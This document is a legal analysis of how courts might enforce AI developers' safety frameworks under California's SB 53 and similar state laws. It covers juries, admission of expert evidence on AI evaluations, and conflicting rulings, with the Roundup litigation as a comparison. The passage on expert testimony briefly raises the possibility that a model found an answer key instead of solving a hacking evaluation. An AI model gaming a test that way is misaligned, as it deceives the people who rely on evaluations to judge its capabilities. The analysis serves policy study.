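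Bonta's current claims against OpenAI, under the UCL and for abatement of a nuisance, would therefore go to a judge. An SB 53 claim might not, because the court expressly limited its ruling to the two statutes before it. The SB 53 penalty clause, in the California Legislature's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15*, provides only for money and doesn't mention injunctions or juries. Justice Leondra Kruger, who agreed with the result in *Nationwide* but not all the reasoning, wrote that government claims for civil penalties generally carry a right to a jury. She distinguished *Tull* because its jurors would only have had to find facts and apply legal standards to them, whereas deciding what is "unfair" requires balancing interests. Whether a developer ran the evaluations in its framework looks much more like the question in *Tull*.

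The best precedent against a jury trial is *DiPirro v. Bondo* (2007). A California appeals court refused a jury under Proposition 65, which requires warnings about toxic chemicals, partly because it saw that law as informational and preventive. SB 53 has a similar aim. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) records the legislature's declared intent "to create more transparency". Pillsbury, a law firm, reads *Nationwide* as support for continuing to try Proposition 65 cases without juries. However, Proposition 65 also provides for injunctions, and it requires the judge to weigh seven factors when setting the penalty, including anything else "that justice may require". SB 53 mentions only the severity of the violation. More likely, a jury would decide whether the developer broke SB 53 and a judge would set the penalty.

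The attorney general could still keep most of the dispute away from a jury. When a case combines equitable and legal claims, California judges usually try the equitable ones first, and their findings generally bind the jury. Suppose the attorney general alleged that the same breach of a framework violated SB 53 and was an "unlawful" practice under the UCL. The judge could decide the equitable UCL claim first and leave nothing for the jury to decide. The court in *Nationwide* noted that nobody had asked it to reconsider the preference for trying equitable claims first.

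Judges have the advantage of being able to explain their decisions. The *Nationwide* majority thought that reasoned rulings by trial judges would teach businesses what to avoid. Kruger replied that only appeals courts make binding precedent, and that they can do so after a jury trial too. She is right, but no court has yet interpreted a framework, so other developers would learn something even from a nonbinding ruling.

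### Which experts the judge will allow

In both jury and bench trials, the judge first decides which experts may testify. The federal test comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), in which two families claimed that a morning-sickness drug had caused their children's birth defects. The Supreme Court told judges to consider whether an expert's method can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often it produces errors, whether standards control its use, and whether scientists in the field generally accept it. Koehler (2019) calls this guidance "sensible, but vague", since a judge still has to decide when an error rate is low enough.

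In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended the judge's duty to experts who rely on technical skill or experience. A tyre analyst had inspected a burst tyre by sight and touch and blamed a defect. The Court upheld the trial judge's refusal to let him testify. It explained that the *Daubert* questions are flexible, but that an expert must be as rigorous in court as in ordinary work. Since December 2023, Rule 702 of the federal evidence rules has stated that the party calling an expert must show that the testimony is more likely than not reliable, including that the opinion reflects a reliable application of the method to the facts. The committee behind the amendment thought that too many judges had been leaving such problems to juries.

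An SB 53 case in a California court would instead fall under *Sargon v. University of Southern California* (2012). Sargon, a small maker of dental implants, accused the university of ruining a clinical trial. Its annual profit had peaked at about $101,000, but its expert put lost profits at between $220 million and roughly $1.2 billion, on the theory that Sargon was as innovative as the market leaders. The California Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of his testimony. Under *Sargon*, a judge must exclude an expert's opinion if it relies on material that experts cannot reasonably use, if the material does not support the expert's reasons, or if the opinion is speculative. But she may not do so merely because she finds the other side's expert more convincing.

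Suppose the attorney general's expert wants to testify that a model was capable of serious cyberattacks when the developer released it. She relies on an unpublished evaluation by an outside laboratory, in which the model completed 30 of 50 hacking tasks. The laboratory keeps the tasks secret so that nobody can train a model on them.

The lack of publication would count against her under *Daubert*, but not decisively, because the Court accepted that some sound work is too new or too specialised to publish. The secrecy is a bigger problem because the developer's expert must be able to repeat the test. The judge would probably order the laboratory to share the tasks in confidence. On error rates, she could say that 30 successes out of 50 is 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 46 to 74. That interval accounts only for chance in the laboratory's choice of tasks. She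 would also need to show that someone had checked whether the model found an answer key instead of solving the task. It would help if the laboratory had fixed the number of attempts in advance and had run the test before anyone thought of suing. When the Ninth Circuit reconsidered *Daubert* in 1995, it gave weight to whether experts had done their research independently of the litigation.

A California judge should probably let the expert describe what the model did. Developers rely on unpublished evaluations for their own release decisions, so they would have trouble arguing that no expert could reasonably use one. But the judge could exclude her conclusion that the model gives attackers "sufficient uplift" as speculation under *Sargon* if no evidence connects it to the 30 completed tasks. The developer might also invoke *People v. Kelly* (1976), which requires general acceptance for new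 scientific techniques in California. The attorney general would reply that counting completed tasks is not a technique that will mystify a jury.

The judge can also admit an expert's testimony but limit how much certainty the expert may express. *Up to the courts* (Skene, 2019) describes a hearing before Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, where a firearms examiner proposed to link shell casings to a defendant's gun "to a reasonable scientific certainty". Rakoff asked for the method's error rate, and the examiner answered, "Zero." Rakoff let the examiner say only that a match was more likely than not. A judge could similarly let an AI expert say that a model passed a test but not that it was dangerous.

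### What studies of judges and jurors have found

Judges do this screening with little scientific training. *Asking the gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001) surveyed 400 state judges about the *Daubert* criteria. Only 5 per cent clearly understood falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be open to disproof, and only 4 per cent clearly understood error rates. In a real case, lawyers and experts would explain both, so the survey shows more about what judges know at the start of a case than what they understand when they rule. It is also 25 years old. But when Margaret Kovera and Bradley McAuliff (2000) gave 144 Florida judges a description of an expert's study in a workplace harassment case, serious flaws in the study's design had little effect on whether the judges would admit it.

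*The Hidden Daubert Factor* (2014) suggests, more charitably, that judges who seem to neglect error rates may consider them indirectly when they assess whether a method is valid. O'Brien, Hawkins and Loesch, in *Scientific Disciplines and the Admissibility of Expert Evidence in Courts*, analysed 575 federal rulings and found that judges favoured natural scientists and medical experts over social scientists, even after allowing for other differences between the cases. AI evaluators don't fit neatly into any of these groups, but a trial that measures how much a chatbot helps novices uses the methods of social science. Judges might therefore be less receptive to such a trial than to a benchmark score, even though the trial is the most direct evidence of uplift.

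A national survey by CSAFE, an American research centre on forensic statistics, found that judges underestimated the error rates of most forensic methods, but much less than lay people and lawyers did. Judges with more training also reported excluding more evidence, according to CSAFE's *Judges and Forensic Science Education* (2021). Nobody knows the error rates of most AI evaluations, so training could teach a judge to ask for an error rate but not to tell whether the figure given was correct.

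Scientists' opinions of the courts are mixed. *How Experts View the Legal System's Use of Scientific Evidence* (Diamond and Lempert, 2025) reports a survey of 367 members of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, 2,211 scientists and engineers who subscribe to the journal *Science*, and 207 professional expert witnesses. In the first two groups, 60 per cent thought the legal system at least somewhat successful in dealing with science, as did 79 per cent of the professional witnesses. On a five-point scale, Academy members averaged 2.82, slightly below neutral, on whether most judges can understand the science, and 2.42 on whether most juries contain jurors who can. These results are not very reliable, because only between 8 and 16 per cent of the people invited completed the full survey, and the professional witnesses make much of their living from testifying. In an earlier survey that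 Diamond and Lempert describe, 53 per cent of 42 antitrust economists said that judges usually or frequently understood the economic issues. Antitrust is a useful comparison because its experts also argue about models of things that nobody can observe directly.

In 1901, Learned Hand asked how jurors could choose between experts whose experience was "confessedly foreign in kind to their own" (quoted in Hans and Saks, *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence*, 2018). Joel Cooper and colleagues tested this in *Complex Scientific Testimony* (1996) by showing mock jurors a civil trial in which two scientists gave evidence on whether industrial chemicals had made the plaintiff ill. Jurors were more persuaded by an expert with better credentials when the testimony was hard to follow, but credentials made no difference when it was simple. This could favour developers, whose researchers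 often have the most impressive experience with the model.

Jurors also miss some flaws in research. McAuliff, Kovera and a colleague (2009) gave 248 adults a harassment case that included an expert's study. The mock jurors noticed when the study had no control group, but not when a confounding factor or the experimenter's bias could explain the result. METR's follow-up study had a subtler flaw of this kind, because programmers held back some tasks. Unlike real jurors, though, the mock jurors read the case alone, without hearing cross-examination or talking to one another.

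Research on real juries is more encouraging. Diamond, Neil Vidmar and colleagues recorded the deliberations of 50 civil juries in Arizona and found that jurors compared experts with one another and with the rest of the evidence, and questioned their motives, rather than simply deferring to them. About half of those trials concerned motor accidents, which jurors have some experience of. *Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025) reviews the wider research and identifies research methods, statistics and probability as the hardest material for jurors. A dispute over whether a 40 per cent chance of crossing a threshold is enough would involve all three.

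Replacing jurors with a judge might change fewer verdicts than these findings suggest. In a study from the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges how they would have decided roughly 4,000 civil cases that went to juries. The judges agreed with the jury on liability 78 per cent of the time, though this doesn't show that either was right. None of this research concerned AI evaluations, and agreement could be lower where jurors can't rely on ordinary experience.

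### Are some questions unsuitable for any court?

Dillon (2018) argues in *Expertise on Trial* that critics of courts often ask too much because they expect individual judges and jurors to be experts in every science that witnesses discuss. But the legal philosopher Lon Fuller raised an objection that would apply even to a judge with a doctorate in machine learning.

In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), Fuller argued that courts are poorly suited to "polycentric" problems, in which every part of the answer depends on the others. One of his examples was a will that left a collection of paintings to two museums in equal shares without saying which museum got which paintings. A museum that receives the Renoir may want the Cézanne less and something else more, so nobody can award one painting without reconsidering the rest. In a trial, each side presents proof and argument on a definite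 claim, which works badly if every possible answer raises new questions and affects people who are not in court. Fuller accepted that most disputes are polycentric to some degree.

The law professor James Henderson applied the argument to products in *Judicial Review of Manufacturers' Conscious Design Choices* (1973). Thicker roof pillars may protect a car's passengers in a rollover, but they also block more of the driver's view and make the car heavier and more expensive. Engineers weigh these effects together. Henderson thought that a court looking at one injury could not sensibly review such trade-offs without safety standards set outside the court. He did not object to cases about manufacturing flaws, because the court could compare the product with the maker's own design.

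AI safeguards involve trade-offs too. A stricter filter on hacking questions also blocks questions from staff trying to fix security flaws. Closer monitoring uses computing power and may slow the service. Delaying a release may let a less careful competitor get ahead, as Anthropic argued when it loosened its policy. A judge deciding whether a developer had chosen the best combination of safeguards would be doing what Fuller warned against.

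Courts nevertheless reviewed product designs for decades afterward. They made the task manageable by asking a plaintiff to identify a particular change that would have prevented the injury, rather than the best possible product. Henderson himself later helped draft the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, which normally requires a plaintiff to show a reasonable alternative design. California goes further. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

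*Soule v. General Motors* (1994) shows how technical these trials can be. Terri Soule's ankles were badly injured when her Camaro collided with another car and a front wheel broke free and crushed the floor beneath her feet. Her experts blamed a bracket and the frame, while General Motors' experts said the force of the crash would have injured her anyway. The California Supreme Court held that jurors had to decide such a question by weighing risks and benefits with the help of experts, not by asking what ordinary drivers expect. It let Soule's $1.65 million verdict stand because the jury had in effect weighed those risks and benefits.

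Medical malpractice cases offer evidence of how well courts decide technical disputes, because researchers can compare outcomes with doctors' reviews of the care. Mark Taragin and colleagues (1992) examined 8,231 closed claims in New Jersey, most of which had settled. Patients received payment in 21 per cent of the cases in which reviewers for the insurer had found the care defensible, and in 91 per cent of those in which they had found it indefensible. Philip Peters (2009) reviewed several studies of jury trials and found that doctors won 80 to 90 per cent of cases with weak evidence of negligence and about half of those with strong evidence. If juries judged AI safety in the same way, they would seldom find against a developer that had been careful, but they would also clear many that had not.

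Patent trials are closer to AI disputes in technical difficulty, but it is harder to tell whether the verdicts are correct. Kimberly Moore found in *Judges, Juries, and Patent Cases* (2000) that patent holders won 68 per cent of jury trials and 51 per cent of trials before judges. Appeals courts affirmed jury and judge decisions at similar rates. This offers some reassurance about juries, but appeals courts defer to a jury's findings of fact, and the parties may have chosen juries for different kinds of case.

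Malpractice and patent trials also have reference points that AI cases lack. A malpractice expert can describe what competent doctors do, and patent lawyers have an official document whose claims an examiner has reviewed. In an AI case, the developer's framework may be the only fixed reference.

Courts are therefore better suited to deciding whether a developer followed its framework than whether the framework was good enough. The first question resembles Henderson's manufacturing flaw, since the court compares what the company did with its own plan. If the framework requires a test for automated cyberattacks before release, the jury does not have to know whether that is the best test or what else the money could have bought. A negligence or nuisance claim raises such questions, although the plaintiff can narrow them by proposing one precaution, such as cutting off a test environment's last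 route to the internet. The nonprofits' attempt to block AI development altogether comes closest to Fuller's problem, because it would affect customers, competitors and whole industries that are not parties to the case.

The distinction no longer holds when a developer promises an adequate result, such as safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" risk. Even then, a judge who reviews how the developer reached its decision does not have to design better safeguards.

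### Help for the judge and jury

Judges can appoint neutral experts but rarely do. Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows it in federal court, and the notes to the rule cite a similar power in California's Evidence Code. For *Court-Appointed Experts* (1993), Cecil and Willging surveyed all 537 active federal trial judges, and 431 answered. Of those who gave an opinion, 87 per cent thought such experts could help. But only 86 judges, or 20 per cent of those who replied, had ever appointed one, and just over half of these had done so only once. Judges said they trusted the opposing sides to bring out the facts, noticed the need too late, or could not arrange payment. Later accounts suggest little change. In *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts* (2013), Sidak, who had served as a neutral expert in a patent case, still described the practice as "rarely employed".

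A neutral expert can be very influential. In 51 of the 58 cases for which Cecil and Willging obtained an answer, the outcome was consistent with the expert's advice. Twenty-one of those judges volunteered that the advice was not the only or most important factor, and the expert may often have been right. Still, the choice of expert could decide an AI case. Judges in the survey often found candidates through personal and professional contacts, which would be risky in a field as small as AI evaluation. A panel would reduce the influence of one person's connections. Judges used two types of independent panel in the silicone breast implant litigation, and the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, lists a report on them.

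*Overcoming Judicial Innumeracy* (Faigman, 2025) proposes a less intrusive option, in which independent scientists review the parties' expert reports as they would a journal article. Faigman had already tried this through a company, JuriLytics. A Mississippi trial court used it to obtain two independent reviews of each side's reports on auditing standards and two more on causation and damages. The company closed in 2020. Some lawyers had wanted reviews that supported their own case, and several judges said they would prefer a nonprofit provider. In an AI case, reviewers could check whether a test measures the ability named in the framework, but they would need access to confidential results.

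A special master, whom the judge appoints to handle part of a case, would be more useful for reviewing the records. The master could list every evaluation the framework required, find the log for each one and report which logs were missing. The court would then need no expert to establish many of these facts. The master could not decide a disputed question in place of a jury without the parties' consent, but a reliable list would leave the parties far fewer facts to dispute.

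Judges in patent cases often hold a tutorial where each side explains the technology before anyone argues about it. Hans recommends tutorials for jurors too, and would let them take notes, ask questions and discuss the evidence during the trial. A short lesson on confidence intervals, using examples unrelated to the case, would help jurors more than first hearing about them from a hostile witness. The judge could also give the jury separate questions, such as whether the framework required a test and whether the developer ran it, so everyone could see which point decided the verdict.

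*Redesigning the Science Court* (Sevier, 2014) revisits an older proposal for a special court for scientific disputes and finds that people perceive a redesigned version as more accurate and legitimate. Public confidence matters, but it is not evidence that the court's decisions would be more accurate. A new court would also take years to create.

Courts can hold joint expert sessions without a new institution, and Australian courts already use them widely. The experts first meet without the lawyers and write down where they agree, then testify together and question each other in front of the judge. In an AI case, the judge could ask them to agree in advance on a preserved copy of the model, the tools, the number of attempts and the computing power, and then to run one test together. They might still disagree about whether the result amounts to "sufficient uplift", but not because they had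 tested different models. Their joint statement could also identify which clause of the framework, if any, each remaining dispute affects, so that the judge could ignore disputes that affect none.

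## Would different courts reach different answers?

A joint test could settle much of a dispute in one court, but another court may hear the same dispute with a different judge and different experts. From January 2028, the attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois will all be able to sue a developer that departs from its framework. Illinois's framework requirement takes effect then, a year after most of the state's act, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A developer would probably publish one framework for all three states, so three courts could interpret the same document.

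Each release can also raise a new claim. A developer that released five major models in a year and skipped the same evaluation each time could face up to 15 claims from the three attorneys general. Private plaintiffs could add more by suing over SB 53 violations under California's Unfair Competition Law, or by using the framework as evidence of negligence. Most of these claims would never reach trial, but a few would be enough to produce conflicting rulings.

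### When different rulings conflict

Courts can reach different results without contradicting each other. Suppose a court in Sacramento finds that a developer ran every required evaluation before a release in March, and a court in Albany finds that it skipped one before a release in September. Both findings may be correct because they concern different releases. Results may also differ because the developer amended its framework between the two releases, or because one attorney general obtained an internal message that the other never saw.

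Two courts could reach opposite findings about the same clause and the same model. For example, a developer might release a model in 2028 under a clause like OpenAI's misalignment clause. If a California judge read the clause as the Midas Project does and a New York judge read it as OpenAI does, the release would be unlawful in California and lawful in New York. The developer could satisfy both courts in later releases by following the stricter reading, so the stricter court would in effect set the rule for the whole country.

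Incompatible orders are worse, because a developer can't obey both. One judge might order a developer to preserve a model so that experts can test it, while another orders the developer to delete it because it is too dangerous to keep.

### How the odds add up

If each court independently has a 30 per cent chance of finding a breach, the developer will probably win any single case, but its chance of winning all *n* cases is only 0.7ⁿ. The chance that it loses at least one is therefore 83 per cent with five courts and 97 per cent with ten. If any of five courts did find a breach, the courts would almost certainly disagree, since the chance that all five find one is about 0.2 per cent.

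Real courts' findings would not be independent of one another. The courts would see many of the same documents, hear from the same small group of experts and read each other's rulings, and a damaging email would hurt the developer in every case. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that the developer's files contain clear evidence of a breach. If they do, each court has a 90 per cent chance of finding a breach, and if they don't, each has a 10 per cent chance. The chance of a finding in any one case is still 30 per cent, because 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. But the chance of at least one finding in five cases falls to 0.25 × (1 − 0.1⁵) + 0.75 × (1 − 0.9⁵), or 56 per cent.

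| Number of cases | At least one breach, independent courts | At least one breach, shared evidence | Courts disagree, shared evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 30 per cent | 30 per cent | – |
| **3** | 66 per cent | 45 per cent | 27 per cent |
| **5** | 83 per cent | 56 per cent | 41 per cent |
| **10** | 97 per cent | 74 per cent | 65 per cent |

All these probabilities are invented. With more shared evidence, the courts would disagree less often, but even in this example, ten courts would probably not all agree.

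### Who is bound by an earlier ruling

Issue preclusion can also make one court's finding binding in later cases, and it favours plaintiffs. A developer that contests an issue and loses may be unable to contest it again, even against a different plaintiff. A new plaintiff is not bound by an earlier plaintiff's loss, because she has not had a chance to be heard. The main exception is a plaintiff whom the earlier one legally represented, such as a member of a class action.

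The leading federal case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Parklane Hosiery Co. v. Shore* (1979). The SEC had sued a hosiery company over a statement to shareholders about a merger, and after a trial without a jury, a judge found the statement materially false. A shareholder who had sued separately then asked the court to treat that question as settled. He would have failed under older law, because neither side could use a judgment unless it bound them both. The Supreme Court let him rely on the finding, although he still had to prove his injury and losses. Similarly, if California's attorney general proved that a developer had skipped a required evaluation, a company harmed by the model could rely on that finding in its own suit.

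The Court told trial judges to refuse preclusion when it would be unfair, such as when the plaintiff could easily have joined the earlier case but waited to see who won. This exception would rarely help a developer after a suit by an attorney general, because private plaintiffs usually can't join one. It might help more against a nonprofit that had stayed out of another nonprofit's lawsuit.

Preclusion may also be unfair if the defendant had little reason to fight the first case. The Court's example was an airline that did not appeal a $35,000 award and later faced a claim for over $7 million. A developer would have a weak argument that a penalty of at most $1 million was too small to justify a full defence, because the Court expected companies to foresee private suits after a government victory. It would have a better objection if the first court had denied it evidence or witnesses that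 could easily have changed the result.

The Court's caution about inconsistent judgments matters most here. The Court repeated an example from the law professor Brainerd Currie, in which a railway collision injures 50 passengers who all sue separately. The railway wins the first 25 cases and loses the 26th. Currie argued that the remaining 24 passengers should not win automatically, since nothing suggests that the 26th verdict is more reliable than the 25 before it.

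If a developer faced five independent cases with a 30 per cent chance of breach in each, it would lose 1.5 on average without preclusion. If its first loss bound every later court, the average would rise to about 3.1. If courts followed Currie, an earlier win would prevent preclusion, so only a loss in the first case would bind the rest. The average would then be 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × (4 × 0.3), or about 2.3. This caution removes nearly half of the extra losses that preclusion would cause, but it makes the first case unusually important.

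State courts have their own rules on when a finding in one case binds a party in a later one, and California's is older than the federal rule. In *Bernhard v. Bank of America* (1942), its supreme court stopped requiring that the earlier judgment bind both sides of the later case. Courts elsewhere must generally give a judgment the effect it would have in the state that issued it, so a California finding could bind a developer in a New York case. It usually could not do so until all appeals in the California case had ended.

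Preclusion applies only to an identical issue that the first court actually decided and needed to decide to reach its judgment. A finding that a developer skipped a test in March doesn't establish that it skipped one in September. The court's reading of a clause might carry over to a later case, but not if the developer has since rewritten the clause. If the first case settles, later plaintiffs usually can't invoke preclusion, because the court hasn't decided the issue. A developer that fears losing the first case therefore has a strong reason to settle it.

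### What happened with Roundup

The lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup show how widely verdicts can vary. More than 100,000 people have sued its maker, Monsanto, claiming that the ingredient glyphosate gave them non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a type of cancer. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate as a probable carcinogen in 2015, but the EPA has consistently concluded that it is unlikely to cause cancer.

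Bayer's *Managing the Roundup™ Litigation* lists 22 trials that ended in a decision between October 2021 and March 2025. Monsanto won 14 and plaintiffs won eight. The list omits the first three trials, all of which Monsanto had lost by May 2019 (Rosenblatt, 2019), so its full record by March 2025 was 14 wins and 11 losses. ABC News' *Georgia jury orders Monsanto parent to pay nearly $2.1 billion* repeats the company's claim to have won 17 of the last 25 trials. That figure seems to include three cases that plaintiffs dropped.

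In the 22 trials on the list, the successful plaintiffs won between $1.25 million and $2.25 billion. Judges later cut many of the largest awards. One judge cut the $2.25 billion award to $400 million, and Carrier Management (2024) reports that a $2 billion award from an earlier trial fell to about $87 million.

Plaintiffs had different medical histories and had used different amounts of Roundup, which explains some of the variation. Local attitudes don't explain much of the rest. In about 13 months, juries in the same Philadelphia court found for plaintiffs four times and for Monsanto three times. In Missouri, one jury awarded a man $1.25 million in October 2023, and the next month another awarded four plaintiffs a total of about $1.56 billion. Horvitz & Levy, a law firm that specialises in appeals, commented in *Georgia jury awards $2 billion against Monsanto in the latest Roundup lawsuit*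 (2025) that it is hard to justify a system in which the same type of evidence can win billions or nothing.

The order of the results also suggests that the trials were not independent. Monsanto won nine in a row and then lost five in a row, according to an article republished by the plaintiffs' law firm Kline & Specter (2024). Such streaks can happen by chance, but lawyers also learned from earlier trials. Both sides chose which cases to settle, so the cases that reached a verdict are not a fair sample of all the claims.

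Appeals courts disagreed about the law as well. A federal pesticide statute bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. Monsanto argued that because the EPA had approved its label without a cancer warning, no state jury could hold it liable for leaving one out. Morgan Lewis (2026), a law firm, lists the Ninth and Eleventh Circuits and state courts in Oregon and California among those that rejected the argument. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, accepted it in August 2024. Nine months later, a Pennsylvania state appeals court upheld a $175 million verdict against Monsanto, so a plaintiff's chances in Pennsylvania could depend on whether a state or federal court heard the case.

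The Supreme Court declined to consider the question in 2022. In *Monsanto Company v. John L. Durnell* (2026), it ruled for Monsanto, reversing the decision that had upheld a $1.25 million award to Durnell, a Missouri man. The vote was seven to two, according to Hjelmaas in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*. The majority treated the EPA's approval of the label as a federal requirement, which a state jury could not add to. The law firm Dechert expects the reasoning to reach other products under similar statutes, such as cosmetics and over-the-counter drugs. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented because she thought the majority had misunderstood the pesticide statute.

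That answer came almost eight years after the first verdict. By then the litigation had cost Bayer more than $10 billion, according to *Bayer's Supreme Court Win in Roundup Case No 'Silver Bullet'* (Feeley and Wind, 2026). The ruling also left open claims that Roundup itself was defective. In October 2026 a St. Louis jury unanimously rejected such claims by three women. *Bayer Wins Roundup Trial as Settlement Decision Looms* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes the case as the first trial of these alternative theories since *Durnell*.

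### Where the comparison with Roundup fails

Courts would have fewer good reasons to differ in a framework case than in the Roundup cases. In Stanford Law School's *Thoughts on Supreme Court’s Monsanto Co. v Durnell Decision*, the law professor Robert Rabin says the core of the Roundup dispute is whether glyphosate causes cancer. Jurors also had to decide whether it had caused one person's cancer, of a type that about one man in 46 develops in his lifetime, and often whether the label needed a warning. A court enforcing SB 53 doesn't have to find that anyone was hurt. It would compare a company's records with its framework, and both are the same whoever sues.

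Verdicts on frameworks should therefore vary less than the Roundup verdicts did, at least for clauses where records can show whether the developer complied. Clauses about "sufficient uplift" could still divide courts as badly as the Roundup cases did. Penalties under SB 53 would vary much less than the Roundup awards because the law caps them, but awards to people injured by a model would not be capped.

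Developers also can't expect much help from *Durnell*. Monsanto won that case because a federal agency had approved its label under a statute that excludes conflicting state requirements, and no federal agency approves safety frameworks.

### Ways to get a single answer

Federal courts can send related cases to one judge for everything before trial. According to Monsanto's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026), a judicial panel sent the federal Roundup cases to a court in northern California in 2016. One judge could then rule once on which experts to admit. But such cases normally return to their original courts for trial, and the panel has no power over state courts, where juries went on reaching their own verdicts in Roundup cases. An attorney general's suit under SB 53 would normally stay in state court too, because it relies on state law and the federal rule for disputes between citizens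 of different states doesn't apply when a state is the plaintiff.

California has a stronger procedure for its own courts. Under section 404 of the Code of Civil Procedure, one judge can take over cases from different counties that share a significant question, and can also try them. The statute lists inconsistent rulings among the dangers to consider. Cases in the same county, such as the two that reached San Francisco in November, don't need this procedure because the court there can combine them. Coordination is probably the best remedy for conflicts within California, but it can't bring in a case from New York or Illinois.

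A class action binds every member whether the class wins or loses, so members gain nothing by waiting for someone else to win first. Federal Rule 23 allows a class where separate suits might impose incompatible standards of conduct on a defendant. Customers who paid the same price after reading the same false safety claim might form a class fairly easily. Companies that suffered different cyberattacks probably could not, and no private class could bind an attorney general.

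The Roundup class settlement will compensate people far more consistently than the verdicts did. A Missouri judge approved the settlement, worth up to $7.25 billion, on 20 November 2026 (Lieb, 2026, *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer over claims Roundup weed killer*). Average payments will range from $10,000 to $165,000, depending on how people used the product, their age at diagnosis and the severity of their illness. Some of the patients' lawyers think this is too little, and people could opt out, as the three women in St. Louis had done. The settlement also doesn't decide whether Roundup causes cancer. In Australia, a single judge heard the science with help from a neutral expert and found that the weight of the evidence did not support a link to the disease. The litigation there ended within months.

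A higher court can settle what a clause means for every trial court below it, but it usually accepts a jury's view of disputed facts. The Missouri Court of Appeals upheld a verdict for Monsanto in 2024 and one against it in 2025. These decisions are consistent, because an appeals court may think that reasonable jurors could have reached either verdict. Appeals courts can also disagree about the law. *The U.S. Court of Appeals*, from the Congressional Research Service, explains that each federal appeals court may decide a question for itself until the Supreme Court rules on it.

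The Supreme Court may be unable to settle a conflict between state courts over a safety framework. It could end the conflict over Roundup labels because that conflict depended on a federal statute, but it can't decide what California's and New York's own acts mean. If the two states' highest courts read the same clause of a framework differently, the conflict could last until the developer rewrote the clause or Congress passed a law.

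A judge can also pause a case to get an agency's view. In *Farmers Insurance Exchange v. Superior Court* (1992), the California Supreme Court put part of an attorney general's UCL suit against insurers on hold so that the state insurance commissioner could consider the dispute first. Framework cases have no obvious equivalent agency. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports under SB 53, but the act doesn't give it the job of deciding whether a developer complied.

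The federal government's position can also change. In May 2022 the U.S. Solicitor General, who represents the government in the Supreme Court, advised the justices not to hear Monsanto's argument about labels. In December 2025 a later Solicitor General advised them to hear it.

### The case for letting courts disagree

An early ruling that binds everyone does lasting damage if it is wrong. In *United States v. Mendoza* (1984), the Supreme Court refused to let private litigants use the federal government's earlier losses against it, as *Parklane* lets them do against companies. One reason was that the first final decision would otherwise settle the law before other courts had examined the question. The first judge to interpret a safety framework may hear from inexperienced lawyers or have to interpret an unusually badly written clause. If a second judge disagrees and explains why, a third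 can choose the better argument. The Supreme Court benefited from such a disagreement in *Durnell*, where it could compare the Third Circuit's reasoning with that of the courts on the other side.

Durnell's lawyer, Ashley Keller, wanted to preserve a role for state juries, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability* (2026). Monsanto (2026) objected that juries could then weigh the same evidence as the EPA and reach different conclusions about the label. Bayer's *Post Durnell Argument Statements* partly exaggerated in warning of "a patchwork of 50 different warning labels", since the juries awarded money and did not write labels. But the company did face conflicting demands in 2019, when California's rules called for a cancer warning and the EPA told manufacturers that adding it would make their labels unlawful.

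A developer has more freedom than Monsanto had, because it can end a disagreement about future releases by rewriting the disputed clause, though it might choose weaker wording. Courts can therefore tolerate some disagreement about what clauses mean, especially in the first few cases. Disagreement about what a developer did is much less useful. If one jury finds that the company ran a test in March and another finds that it didn't, one of them is wrong, and later courts learn nothing from the conflict. So judges should be more willing to apply issue preclusion to findings about a developer's conduct than to interpretations of its framework.

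## What could a court order or penalise when the terms are vague?

A developer that loses the argument over what a clause means can still object that the clause was too unclear to justify a penalty for breaching it. Constitutional due process requires the government to give fair notice of what a law demands before punishing anyone for breaking it. Vagueness limits a judge's orders about future conduct more strictly than it limits penalties.

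### How much notice the Constitution requires

A law is too vague if people of ordinary intelligence cannot reasonably understand what it prohibits, or if it encourages arbitrary enforcement. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), the Ninth Circuit applied this test to a California statute on children's data. The statute barred businesses from using a child's information in ways "materially detrimental" to the child's well-being, and allowed some other uses only in "the best interests of children". The state gave easy examples of harm, such as recommending tobacco or gambling, but the judges were more concerned about lost sleep and hurt feelings, on which the statute gave no guidance. They accepted that "best interests" has a clear meaning in family law, where a judge studies one child, but a business would have to apply the phrase in advance to every child who might use its service. The court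 left in place a preliminary injunction against these provisions.

Courts tolerate more vagueness in laws that regulate business and carry only civil penalties. *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015) is the leading example for security promises. Hackers broke into the computers of Wyndham, a hotel group, three times in 2008 and 2009. They allegedly compromised more than 619,000 payment cards and caused $10.6 million in fraudulent charges, according to Cooley's *Third Circuit Upholds the FTC's Data Security Enforcement Authority* (2015). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had never issued a general rule on data security, so it sued under the broad statutory ban on unfair practices. Wyndham argued that nobody had told it what security the ban required.

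The Third Circuit held that a company is not entitled to "such precision as would eliminate all close calls", as quoted in JD Supra's *Third Circuit Not Hospitable to Wyndham*. It was enough that Wyndham could reasonably foresee that a court might find its conduct unlawful. The FTC had published a data security guide in 2007, as well as its complaints against other companies. Wyndham's alleged conduct was also far from a close call, because the FTC accused it of having no firewalls at critical points and hackers had got in twice before the third attack.

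However, the FTC was not seeking a fine, and a judge might expect clearer notice before imposing one under SB 53. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), the company had distilled a solvent contaminated with PCBs, which are toxic, and the EPA interpreted its disposal rules as forbidding this. A federal appeals court accepted the EPA's interpretation but cancelled a $25,000 fine because General Electric could not have predicted it with enough certainty. A judge in a framework case could likewise apply the stricter interpretation to future releases without penalising the developer for the first one.

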